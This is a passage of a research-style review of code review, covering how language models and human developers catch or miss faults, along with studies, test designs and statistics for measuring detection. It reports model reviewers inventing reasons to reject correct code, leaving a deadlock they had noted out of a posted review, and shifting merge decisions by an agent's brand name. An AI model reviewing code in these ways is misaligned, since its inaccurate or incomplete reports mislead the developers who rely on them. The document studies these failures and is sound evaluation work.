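The result for Gemini is less certain than it appears in the table. When Jin and Chen ran the third prompt again for a later experiment, Gemini's false alarm rates were 25.0%, 30.1% and 20.0%, all below its rates under the plain prompt. The other four models still rejected more correct code than under the plain prompt. Jin and Chen also used only one wording for each kind of request, so part of the effect may come from the wording.

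Both longer prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the experiment doesn't show that careful reasoning makes reviews worse. Jin and Chen cite earlier work in which models did better when they analysed the code before deciding. Telling a model to repair a program may suggest that the program needs repair. The models often invented reasons for rejecting correct programs. In 4,190 explanations for these rejections, they claimed faulty logic 48% of the time, usually without an example input to demonstrate it, and 14% of the time they relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain.

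Running a model's proposed fix can help check whether the model was right to reject the original code. Jin and Chen overturned a rejection if the original program passed the tests and the fix either behaved the same or broke something. On HumanEval, this cut the average false alarm rate from 54.8% to 16.3%, with a small rise in misses for most models. The method relied on the benchmark's own tests, and a reviewer of new code may not have tests that good.

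### The same snippet under another agent's name

A small one-person experiment from 2026 changed only the name of the coding agent that had supposedly submitted the code. GPT-5.6 Sol generated 100 pairs of Python snippets. The snippets in each pair were identical except for one planted bug. The clean version passed its tests, and the buggy one failed at least one. The experimenter used 63 of the pairs, ten checked by hand and 53 screened by another model.

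The reviewers were Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, with their thinking modes off. Each chose whether to merge or test each snippet. In the main version, testing took three minutes and merging a bug wasted two hours, 40 times as long. At that ratio, merging makes sense only if the chance of a bug is below 2.5%. Since half the snippets had a bug, a reviewer who couldn't tell them apart should have tested everything.

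The experimenter recorded the probability that each model gave to merging. With no author named, Qwen's averaged 0.16 for clean snippets and 0.09 for buggy ones, so a bug lowered it by only 0.07. Naming Claude Opus 4.6 as the author raised the probability by 0.19. A made-up name raised it by about 0.08, so part of the increase came from having any name at all. The reviewers' training data probably predates Opus 4.6, which suggests that Qwen was responding to the Claude brand rather than to that model's record.

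With gpt-oss, every family of names lowered the probability of merging. OpenAI's names lowered it least, while Gemma's changed 34 of 126 decisions from merging to testing. The label "an external assistant", which has no reputation, lowered the probability by 0.20. The reviewers ranked the agents differently, and Qwen was least likely to merge code labelled with names from its own family. The experimenter found no consistent preference for agents from a reviewer's own country or for openly released models. The direction of an effect could depend on the language of the instructions. A made-up name made Qwen more likely to merge in English and less likely in Polish and Chinese.

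These effects are averages over clean and buggy snippets. They show that labels changed the models' tendency to merge code, but not whether any label helped the models tell clean snippets from buggy ones.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, covers that part for security faults. It gave eight models the same code, in three programming languages, with different surrounding text. The text varied the author (a principal security engineer or a new junior developer), the task (checking that the code meets security standards or looking for threats) and the verdict of an earlier scan. Changing the task had the largest average effect. Detection and false alarm rates rose or fell together by nearly equal amounts, so precision barely changed. A model often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the real vulnerability. The output format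 limited explanations to ten words, which may have hidden some correct reasoning, but the steady precision suggests that an alarming label mostly makes a model more likely to call any code vulnerable.

### Recognising a fault and reporting it

When a model misses a fault, it may be unable to recognise the fault, or it may be able to recognise it but not report it. A better question can help in the second case but probably not in the first. KatanaLarp concludes that the models could recognise the failures all along but didn't mention them unprompted.

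One of the article's own examples is hard to reconcile with that account. A function for exporting a database table loaded every row into memory, which would crash most servers on a table with 500 million rows. The review wrongly praised the code for reading rows a few at a time, which is different from staying silent about a known fault. The model could explain why loading so many rows is dangerous, but that doesn't show it had noticed the function doing this. Several models in *Articulate but Wrong* made the same kind of mistake with integer division.

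Records of a model's reasoning give better evidence that it noticed a fault but didn't report it. *Models are worse at reviewing their own code* (Caridad, 2026) describes a review in which GPT-5.5 listed two key issues in its reasoning but left one out of the posted review. The omitted issue was a deadlock, where operations block each other indefinitely. Caridad attributes such omissions partly to Codex's built-in instructions, which restrict reviews to problems the code's author would want to fix. He reports that asking for seven to ten comments brought GPT-5.5's low detection rate back up.

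Caridad works for the review vendor Greptile, and he doesn't give the detection rate before and after that change. One trace shows that a model can fail to report a fault it has found, but not how often this happens. His main comparison also measured only detection, so the extra comments may have included many false alarms, as in the first CR-Bench test.

A tester can also say that a program contains a bug without saying what it is. Salesforce describes a benchmark in which models write a test to expose a bug, either knowing that the program is faulty or having to decide that first. *VIBEPASS*, a summary, reports that models that knew about the bug averaged 71.2% on a measure of their tests when their earlier judgement of the program had been right, and 33.6% when it had been wrong. Many misses therefore seem to be failures to locate the bug, since these models already knew there was one.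 The programs that models misjudged were probably also harder, which would explain part of the difference.

A model may also reject buggy code without recognising the bug. When the models Jin and Chen tested correctly rejected buggy HumanEval programs, their explanations named the right type of bug only 44% to 65% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. These figures probably understate how often the models recognised the bug. In the paper's example, the model pointed to the faulty loop condition and described the correct one, but GPT-4o marked the explanation wrong because it classified the bug as missing logic instead of a wrong value.

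The two cached versions of `quote`, one with a single rate for all currencies and one with a rate for each, could separate these possibilities. The tester would request an open review of both, then ask what happens when a customer paying in yen follows one paying in dollars. If the model misses the faulty cache in the open review but answers the question correctly for both versions, it can recognise the fault but needed prompting to raise it. If it says the yen customer would get the wrong price in both versions, it is responding to the question rather than the code. If it says the price would be right in both, it hasn't recognised the fault even with a strong hint. The reasoning from the open review might show whether the model noticed the fault and left it out or never considered it, although published reasoning is often only a summary. Similarly, when a human reviewer finds a fault after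 being told what to look for, it is unclear whether they would have raised it unprompted.

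## Human reviewers and AI-generated code

People also find more faults when they know what to look for. Two online experiments at the University of Zurich measured this by planting security faults in code written by people. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 developers to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. For 80 of them, the code contained an SQL injection, a well-known fault in which a program puts a user's text directly into a database command, so the user can add commands of their own. For the other 66, the code accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an unfair advantage by entering a negative number.

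After the first review, the researchers revealed that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it. They invited anyone who had missed it to look again.

| Planted fault | Developers | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked number | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 |

(The paper's text gives 18% for the unchecked number, but 14 of 66 is 21%.)

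The two faults have the same cause and a similar fix, so the difference is probably due to how well known they are. SQL injection appears in textbooks, and developers already know what the attack looks like. Lack of effort is a poor explanation, because both versions also contained an ordinary bug, which the two groups found at similar rates (49% and 56%).

The 20 late discoveries followed both a warning and a second look, and either might have helped. A few developers also said they had noticed the SQL injection the first time but hadn't been confident enough to report it. Some of the models had also recognised a fault without reporting it.

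### One developer in 33 noticed the logged password

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 150 developers to four groups and had each developer review the code once, with no second look. The code, 160 lines of Java, registers users for a website and has two planted faults. It protects passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. If a database command fails, it also writes the command to a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password.

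| Instructions | Developers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Same, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% in the last cell, which doesn't match its own count.)

The logged password is the closest of these faults to a hidden behaviour. It is a side effect that occurs only when something else goes wrong, and the researchers had told everyone to assume that the tests passed. The one developer who found it without being prompted worked at a bank that warns its staff about sensitive data in logs.

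By the paper's counts, 84 of the 117 developers given a security prompt found at least one fault (72%), compared with 8 of the 33 others (24%). Prompted developers were therefore three times as likely to find a fault. The paper's headline figure of "eight times as likely" is a ratio of odds. Neither checklist improved on the plain instruction, even though the shorter one contained only items relevant to this code.

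Reviewers were more likely to find the logged password when they spent longer on the review, but the prompt still had a large effect after the researchers adjusted for review time. They don't report average times for each group.

The researchers counted only remarks that identified the planted fault, not vague worries about security. But neither experiment included a clean version of the code, so the results don't show how many false warnings the prompt produced. KatanaLarp's results from asking models pointed questions have the same limitation.

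### Starting from a model's review

Tools can also give reviewers hints. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) recruited 29 developers with professional experience, who completed 72 reviews of 12 small Java and Python programs in which the researchers had planted 48 issues. A third of the reviews started from scratch, a third from a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and a third from a review that the researchers had written themselves but presented as automatic, which listed every planted issue.

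| | From scratch | With ChatGPT's review | With a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Minutes taken (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Minutes taken (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and the developers who received one added few of the rest. Tufano and colleagues think the supplied review steered them. Developers who started from scratch commented on 484 different lines in total, while those given ChatGPT's review commented on 371, mostly near the places it had marked. The developers with ChatGPT's review also kept 89% of its points on average. Two outside developers rated the points beyond the planted issues as less serious than the planted ones, and ChatGPT missed some serious issues,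 such as a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of 16.

The identical medians are only weak evidence that ChatGPT's review made no difference to how many issues reviewers found. In the paper's statistical model, the review left the odds of finding an issue almost unchanged, but the 95% interval runs from about half the odds to about double. The differences in time were not statistically significant either, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings. Most of the planted issues concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, so 50% is a poor estimate of the share of bugs that professionals catch.

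Tufano and colleagues recommend reviewing the code before reading the model's review, but they didn't test that order, and developers may not like it. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, in which developers tried one tool that supplied a review at the start and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred the first, although their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. This doesn't show that they detected more problems with a review supplied at the start, and that arrangement seems to have narrowed reviewers' attention in the earlier experiment.

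### Human code with an AI label

None of these developers believed they were reviewing AI-written code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tested whether believing that code is AI-written changes how people read it. The 32 participants, from 20 organisations, reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. All the code came from open-source projects and predated ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, except for the faults and untidy passages the researchers added.

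The researchers labelled some passages as the work of CodeForgeAI, an invented tool. They rotated the labels so that each passage was labelled for some participants and unlabelled for others. An eye tracker recorded fixations, which are pauses of more than 200 milliseconds on one spot, and saccades, the jumps between fixations. Short jumps suggest close reading, and long ones suggest skimming.

Participants fixated longer on labelled code, up to 60% longer when the code was complex, but their eye movements between fixations were about the same length. Khojah and colleagues conclude that the label drew more attention to the code but did not make participants read it more thoroughly.

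Part of the extra time may have nothing to do with AI. Each label included a date and the supposed prompt, and the researchers highlighted the labelled passage on the screen. A highlighted note with a person's name and a description of the task might also have held people's attention, so it would be a useful control.

Khojah and colleagues told participants that they wouldn't assess performance, and they didn't score who found the planted faults, so their experiment has no detection rate. They cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, but that was a correlation. They also describe an experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when a patch appeared to come from a machine. That would be a poor way to find hidden behaviours. Khojah and colleagues supplied no tests, so their participants couldn't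 make that shift.

In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 reported using the same criteria for labelled and unlabelled code. Fourteen had used the prompt in their review, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. The prompt could help with one labelled function, for example, whose name indicates a conversion from Celsius to Kelvin but whose documentation describes a conversion to Fahrenheit. The prompt also indicates Kelvin, which gives a reviewer more evidence about which was intended.

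### Maintainers and the 68% baseline

In most of these experiments, the reviewers had never seen the project before. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. METR didn't tell them which patches came from people.

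The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though all had already passed review. Standards change and maintainers disagree, so a rejection is weak evidence that a patch is bad.

METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%. The automated score stays the same, because every human patch passes the benchmark's tests. Before the adjustment, the maintainers' scores were 34.9 percentage points below the automated ones on average, and afterwards they were 24.2 points below. Those two gaps are enough to work out the approximate averages behind them:

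| Average over five models | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the automated tests | 58% | 58% |
| Accepted by a maintainer | 23% | 33% |

METR therefore concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

The adjustment would be right if maintainers rejected 32% of good patches at random and never accepted a bad one. If they sometimes accept bad patches, the adjusted score is too high. If they recognised some of the human patches, which METR says is possible, the 68% baseline may be too high and the adjusted score too low. The baseline also comes from only 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty. Moving the baseline across that range would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points.

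METR counted every patch that failed the automated tests as a rejection. To check this assumption, maintainers looked at 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests. The rate of bad tests was much lower than in OpenAI's audit of tasks that were hard for its model.

### Reasons for rejecting a patch

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejected patch, though a few rejections had no recorded reason. METR ranks the reasons roughly by seriousness. The least serious is poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that breaks project conventions. Next is damage to other code, and the most serious is a failure of core functionality, meaning the patch doesn't fix the issue or has bugs.

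The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

A lost quirk or an unwanted side effect would count as damage to other code or as core failure. But the rejection rates can't serve as detection rates, because there was no oracle to confirm the maintainers' complaints or check the patches they accepted. The maintainers also lacked two of their usual aids, since they couldn't run the project's automated checks and METR told them only that the patches had passed a set of tests.

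METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. Newer models might also do better. The changes were small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions, so the study provides little evidence about how maintainers handle a change of several thousand lines.

### What practitioners think is happening

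A reviewer with one small patch and no deadline is in a better position than many reviewers at work. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected explanations of how coding agents are changing review. They used a model to label the claims in a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads, with a supporting quotation for each claim. From those labels, they built a causal theory by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

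One common complaint is that agents produce code faster than people can read it, which leaves less time to review each change. Another is that developers who no longer write the code stop learning how it works, so they know less about it when they review the next change. The theory's central claim is that agents can improve or damage a project's software, depending on the expertise of its reviewers and how the team organises review, so neither outcome is inevitable.

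Agarwal and colleagues built their theory from practitioners' posts, so it describes what people believe about review and does not measure how many faults they miss. They acknowledge that their sources over-represent early adopters, include advocacy by vendors, and may include posts written by a model. They offer the theory as a set of hypotheses to test.

The researchers turned to opinions because the GitHub data supported contradictory conclusions. In their sample, more than half of the merged pull requests by agents had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for human pull requests. However, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests, while the comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's depends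 on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer or as the author.

Agarwal and colleagues also contrast the fall in unreviewed code with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true, because more pull requests may get a review while each review becomes more superficial. The share of pull requests with no review doesn't measure how thorough the reviews are.

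### Should agents replace human reviewers?

In *The End of Code Review*, a position paper with no new data, Monperrus (2026) argues that requiring people to inspect agents' code is a dead end. He thinks an agent can produce hundreds of lines of plausible, consistent code with subtle errors, and that people will approve it because it looks right and passes its tests. He also argues that serious scrutiny takes too much effort and that the review queue grows as agents get faster. He proposes that an independent agent should review most changes, and that people should step in when the agent is uncertain or the risk is high.

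The Zurich experiments support part of Monperrus's case. If 32 of 33 developers overlook a password in a log file, unprompted human review is a weak safeguard against that kind of fault. Review is also time-consuming, and Monperrus cites estimates that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it.

His evidence that agents would do better is weaker. He relies partly on high scores on SWE-bench, whose tests accept many patches that METR's maintainers would reject. He also describes agents' reviews as deterministic, but Song found that two reviews by the same model often listed different errors. An agent can run code and trace data through a whole program, but the agents in Yang and colleagues' benchmark mostly read and searched code.

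The few direct comparisons don't settle whether ChatGPT or human reviewers review code better. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT found an average of 42% of the planted issues and developers working alone found a median of 50%, but the experiment used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews of 179 pull requests with the improvements that human reviewers had suggested. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of those improvements, though about 40% of its additional findings were meaningful. If that pattern holds for newer models, replacing human reviewers with a model would lose many useful comments, while using a model alongside them would add some.

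Another objection is that the model that writes the code and the model that reviews it may share blind spots. Monperrus raises this for security faults, and answers that specialised security models should do the security review. More generally, he suggests using several agents, preferably based on different models, and requiring them to agree before a change goes ahead.

Using different models to review code helps only to the extent that they miss different faults. In both the Python 2 experiment and the test on known vulnerabilities, the models shared some of their failures. Requiring several agents to approve each change should catch more faults than relying on one, but it would also block more correct changes, since any one agent could reject them. Human reviewers also miss some of the same faults as each other, as the results for the unchecked number suggest. But the faults people miss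 may differ from those models miss, which is a reason to keep some human review even if the average person finds fewer faults than the average agent.

Monperrus would reserve human review for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given. Lost quirks fit that description well, but such changes are hard to identify in advance. The new rounding in `quote` looks like a routine tidy-up, which he would leave to agents. Only somebody who remembers the accounts department's script would know that a person should review it.

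## How the test designs differ and what their rates mean

Most studies of hidden behaviours measure one of three quantities, so the same rate can mean different things in different studies. Occurrence is how often the code has a hidden behaviour, exposure is how often a test reveals it, and reporting is how often a reviewer mentions it.

One of the more complete designs for measuring reporting comes from hardware. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested 12 models on 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The two modules in a pair have the same specification, but one is correct and the other fails in simulation. The model sees one module at a time and judges whether it meets the specification. (This is a separate study from the WordPress one by Mahmud and colleagues.)

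| Study | Source of the behaviour | Oracle | Clean comparison | Reviewer | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Articulate but Wrong* | Models' rewrites of Python 2 code | Behaviour under Python 2 | Benign controls | The model that wrote the rewrite | Occurrence, reporting |
| Mahmud and colleagues | Models' rewrites of WordPress files | 630 hidden checks | Untouched files | None | Occurrence |
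| Gruber and colleagues | Existing Python test suites | Runs in random orders | Runs in a fixed order | None | Occurrence, in code that predates AI agents |
| Zhao and colleagues | Agents' programs | Held-out tests | Reference programs | None | Exposure |
| Wang and colleagues | Agents' accepted patches | Human patch, then inspection | Human patch | None | Exposure |
| Pradel | Merged pull requests | Old code, then hand labels | Intended changes | A model shown the difference | Reporting, after exposure |
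| Sarker and Lahiri | Defects planted in security patches | Known from planting | Developers' patches | A model | Exposure, reporting |
| Jin and Chen | Buggy benchmark programs | Benchmark tests | Correct programs | Five models | Reporting |
| Pereira and colleagues | Past bugs | The later fix | None | Model agents | Reporting |
| Braz and colleagues | Planted security faults | Known from planting | None | Developers | Reporting |
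| METR | Agents' patches | Benchmark tests | Merged human patches | Maintainers | Acceptance rate |
| Mahmud | Mostly models' failed Verilog | Simulation | Correct module | 12 models | Reporting |

*Articulate but Wrong* is the only study in the table that measures both how often faults occur and how often they are reported in the same AI-written code. Of its 660 rewrites of semantic traps, 83 (12.6%) were both wrong and endorsed. Multiplying an occurrence rate from one study by a miss rate from another wouldn't give a meaningful figure, because the faults that models introduce may be much easier or harder to notice than those planted by testers in another study.

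Even two exposure rates may not be comparable, because the sets of patches tested can differ. In an example from Wu and colleagues, two test generators together caught 51 of 189 Java patches (27%), while another set of generated tests caught 274 of 381 (72%). The 189 patches included both correct and incorrect ones, whereas earlier researchers had already labelled all 381 as incorrect.

### Five versions of `quote`

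A tester could measure reporting for all three kinds of hidden behaviour with the shop's old function. Suppose a pull request adds type hints to `quote` and promises no change in behaviour:

```python
def quote(items: list[float], currency: str) -> int:
```

Reviewers see the old function beside the new one, since otherwise they couldn't notice a lost quirk. The tester prepares five versions of the pull request. The clean version adds only the hints. Each of the others also adds one line and replaces one:

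| Version | Added line | Replacement line | Check it should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | none | none |
| Lost quirk | `total = round(total)` | `return total` | A basket worth 2.5 should cost 3 |
| Module state | `_rates = {}` (top of file) | `rate = _rates.setdefault("rate", load_rate(currency))` | Ten dollars, then a ten-dollar item in yen, should give 10 and 1500 |
| Side effect | `items.sort()` | `for price in items:` | The caller's list should keep its order |
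| Harmless edit | `prices = sorted(items)` | `for price in prices:` | none |

The clean version shows how often a reviewer objects to `quote` or to the hints. The three faulty versions have to be separate because a rejection of a file with all three behaviours wouldn't show which one the reviewer had noticed.

The test includes the harmless edit because a reviewer might reject any pull request that contains more than its description promises. Such a reviewer would reject all three faulty versions and accept the clean one, and so would appear to understand the code. A reviewer who does understand it will accept `sorted(items)`, which returns a new list, and object to `items.sort()`, which reorders the original.

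The same person or model should write the harmless edits and the faulty ones, because planted code can contain clues that it was planted. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) found model-planted bugs in an existing benchmark with variable names and values that referred to the bug, such as a string containing "bug introduction". *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) warns that a sudden change of style may also reveal planted code.

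Each faulty version should contain exactly one hidden behaviour. The version with `setdefault` always returns the first stored rate, but it doesn't also lose log entries, because Python still calls `load_rate` every time. The version with `items.sort()` would also crash if the caller passed a tuple, a fixed sequence that the old function accepts, but the type hint `list[float]` rules that out.

To confirm the versions, the tester runs all three checks on all five, restarting Python each time to clear any stored rate. Exactly three of the 15 results should be failures. Comparing the clean and harmless versions with the old function on many random baskets would help catch differences the tester didn't think of.

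Code can fail a check without having a bug. In six of Mahmud's initial 120 pairs, the "buggy" module was equivalent to the correct one and failed only because of how the simulator handled timing or starting values. Those six pairs accounted for 59 of the 118 times reviewers appeared to miss a bug, so half of the apparent misses were errors in the check.

### One twin per reviewer

A person shouldn't review two versions of `quote`. Someone who has just approved the hints alone will look straight at the two extra lines in the next version, and someone who reads `sorted(items)` after `items.sort()` may see the side effect only because of the contrast. Mahmud's models also did better with this kind of help. When they saw both modules at once, most picked the correct one more reliably than they could judge the two separately. (Some weaker models changed their choice when the order changed, which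 Llama 3.3 70B did on 20 of 114 pairs.)

A model can review every version if each review is in a fresh session, with no memory of the others. With human reviewers, the tester needs many functions and should rotate the versions, so that each reviewer sees one version of each function and every version gets some reviewers. Many functions are necessary anyway, because results from `quote` alone would be weak evidence about other code.

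### The right line for the wrong reason

Suppose a reviewer marks `items.sort()` and writes that the loop will crash because `sort()` returns `None`. The method does return `None`, but the loop uses `items`, so nothing crashes. The reviewer has rejected a faulty version and marked the right line but missed the fault, which is that `sort()` changes the caller's list.

The tester should record the verdict and the explanation separately. This comment is a correct rejection, but it counts as a miss in the detection rate for side effects, and it also contains a false claim. "This reorders the caller's list" would be a hit, even if the reviewer doesn't know which web page prints the basket. On the clean and harmless versions, any claim that the pull request changes behaviour is a false alarm. A remark that the old code already rounds refunds oddly is not a false alarm, because it is true. *Beyond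 Single Bugs* acknowledges that its scoring penalises correct reports of this kind.

Reviewers differ in how often they identify the real defect when they reject buggy code. In Mahmud's audit of 1,309 correct rejections, 94% of the explanations identified the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy modules and correctly explained only 41%. The two models that first judged the explanations each favoured reviewers from their own family, by up to 9 percentage points, so it is worth adding a judge from another family and some human checking.

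Asking for the explanation before the verdict also helps, which Jin and Chen's prompts didn't do. Mahmud tested this on three models that had already benefited from a prompt that put the explanation first and told them to trace the code step by step. Putting the explanation first, without the tracing instruction, raised their accuracy by 8 points on average. Adding only the tracing instruction, with the verdict still first, lowered it by about 1 point. The gain from putting the explanation first may be smaller for models that already reason before they answer.

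### What 70 hits and 20 false alarms mean

Suppose a reviewer reads versions of 200 different functions, catches 70 of the 100 faulty ones and flags 20 of the 100 clean ones, half of which contain a harmless edit. The detection rate is 70%, but another 100 functions would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express that uncertainty. With *p* = 0.70, *n* = 100 and *z* = 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), it is:

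```text
centre     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)                = 0.693
half-width = z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)      = 0.088
```

This gives a range of about 60% to 78%. The same formula puts the false alarm rate between 13% and 29%. A simpler formula, *p* plus or minus *z*√(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), gives almost the same answer for 70 out of 100 but fails when the rate is near 0% or 100%. If a reviewer catches 20 out of 20, the simpler formula gives a range of zero width at 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

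Neither rate shows how many of the reviewer's warnings would be right in ordinary work, because half of the test files were faulty. If 5% of real changes are faulty, 1,000 changes would give:

| | Faulty | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 190 | 225 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 760 | 775 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 225 flags (about 16%) are right, compared with 70 of 90 (78%) in the test itself. Given the uncertainty in the false alarm rate alone, the 16% could be anywhere from 11% to 22%. For half of the flags to be right, the reviewer would have to flag fewer than 4% of clean changes.

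The reviewer might still be useful, because 1.9% of the 775 changes that passed are faulty, compared with 5% before review. Whether that reduction justifies investigating 190 false alarms depends on how much harm a fault would do and how long each alarm takes to check. False alarms were also the larger problem for most of Mahmud's reviewers. Eleven of the 12 missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but the false alarm rates ranged from 2% to 59%. GPT-4.1 caught 98% of the buggy modules but judged both modules correctly in only 40% of the pairs.

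An incomplete list of bugs also lowers measured precision, as it did in CR-Bench. *PROBE* (2026) compares the bugs that agents find in 20 repositories with 2,457 that maintainers later fixed. From the rate of fixes, it estimates that maintainers would eventually fix between 5,200 and 9,400 of the bugs present at the start. A perfect reviewer that reported exactly those bugs would therefore have a precision of only 26% to 47% against the current list.

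### Repeated runs and paired tests

The 60% to 78% range assumes 100 separate functions. If the tester ran a model five times on each of 20 faulty functions, 70 hits out of 100 would be much weaker evidence. The same applies to the Python 2 experiment, which had 20 snippets per group. Repeated runs add little evidence because they tend to give the same verdict. For example, when Mahmud ran three models five times on each module, 93% to 94% of the modules received five identical verdicts.

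The effective number of independent reviews is roughly the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per function and *r* is the correlation between them. With five runs and a correlation of 0.9, 100 reviews are equivalent to about 22 independent ones. If the runs always agreed, the 100 reviews would amount to 14 hits in 20 functions, and the Wilson interval would widen to 48% to 85%. Repeated runs still help measure how consistent a model is, but a more precise detection rate requires more functions.

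Pairing can make a comparison more precise. Suppose reviewers A and B both read the same 100 faulty files, and A catches 70 while B catches 80. McNemar's test ignores the files on which they agree and asks whether the remaining files split more unevenly than coin tosses would:

| | Only A catches it | Only B catches it | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewers mostly agree | 5 | 15 | 0.04 |
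| The reviewers often disagree | 20 | 30 | 0.20 |

The totals are 70 and 80 in both rows, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 25 in the first row and one time in five in the second. The test also works for one model reading the same files under two prompts. It doesn't apply when two groups of developers follow different instructions, as in the password experiment by Braz and colleagues, because no developer has a result under both conditions. The pairs must also be independent, so five runs on the same file can't count as five pairs.

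### Estimating the bugs nobody found

Planted bugs can also help estimate how many natural bugs remain in a program. Harlan Mills described the method in a 1972 report for IBM. Gerald Weinberg had earlier written about planting bugs, but as a way to train and motivate programmers. A 1981 guide from the US National Bureau of Standards gives Mills's estimate as *E* = *IS*/*K*, where *S* is the number of planted bugs, *K* is the number of those the testers found, and *I* is the number of natural bugs they found.

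If testers find 70 of 100 planted bugs, they have probably found 70% of the natural ones too. If they have found 14 natural bugs, the estimated total is 14 × 100 / 70 = 20, so six remain. Even if both kinds of bug are equally easy to find, chance alone makes the estimate uncertain by about six either way.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about how easy natural bugs are to find. If they were half as easy to find as assumed, the 14 found would be 35% of them, so there would be 40 in total and 26 left to find.

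Mills also gave a formula for the confidence that a program has no natural bugs when testers find every planted bug and no others. With 99 planted bugs, the confidence is 99%. But if the planted bugs were all obvious, testers could find all 99 and miss any number of subtle natural bugs, and the formula would still give 99%.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

The evidence on whether planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones is mixed, and most of it comes from running programs rather than reading them. An early experiment, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, used 17 Pascal programs that different programmers had written for the same task. The researchers made 408 copies with one planted error each and measured how long each copy ran before it failed. Some errors of both kinds were very hard to expose and others weren't, and the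 researchers concluded that planted and natural errors were about equally hard to find.

That supports Mills's assumption only weakly, because two groups can both vary widely and still have different averages. The experiment also contradicted two related assumptions, since errors of the same type were not equally hard to find and planted errors sometimes corrected natural ones.

*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) cites later work in which planted errors gave good estimates of how many easy errors remained, but not how many hard ones. This is a serious weakness because most errors that remain after review are hard ones.

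Mutants, the small mechanical edits that testers use as planted defects, have been studied more. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared 230,000 mutants with 357 real faults in five Java programs. For 73% of the real faults, a test suite that could detect certain mutants would also detect the fault. Another 10% needed new or stronger kinds of edit to create such mutants, and the remaining 17% had no such link. Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even after the researchers accounted for how much code the tests ran.

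The choice of mutants also affects what a rate means. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults. About 10% of the mutants were strongly linked to a real fault, and about half of the faults had a strongly linked mutant. According to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), standard mutants may over-represent simple arithmetic and logic errors.

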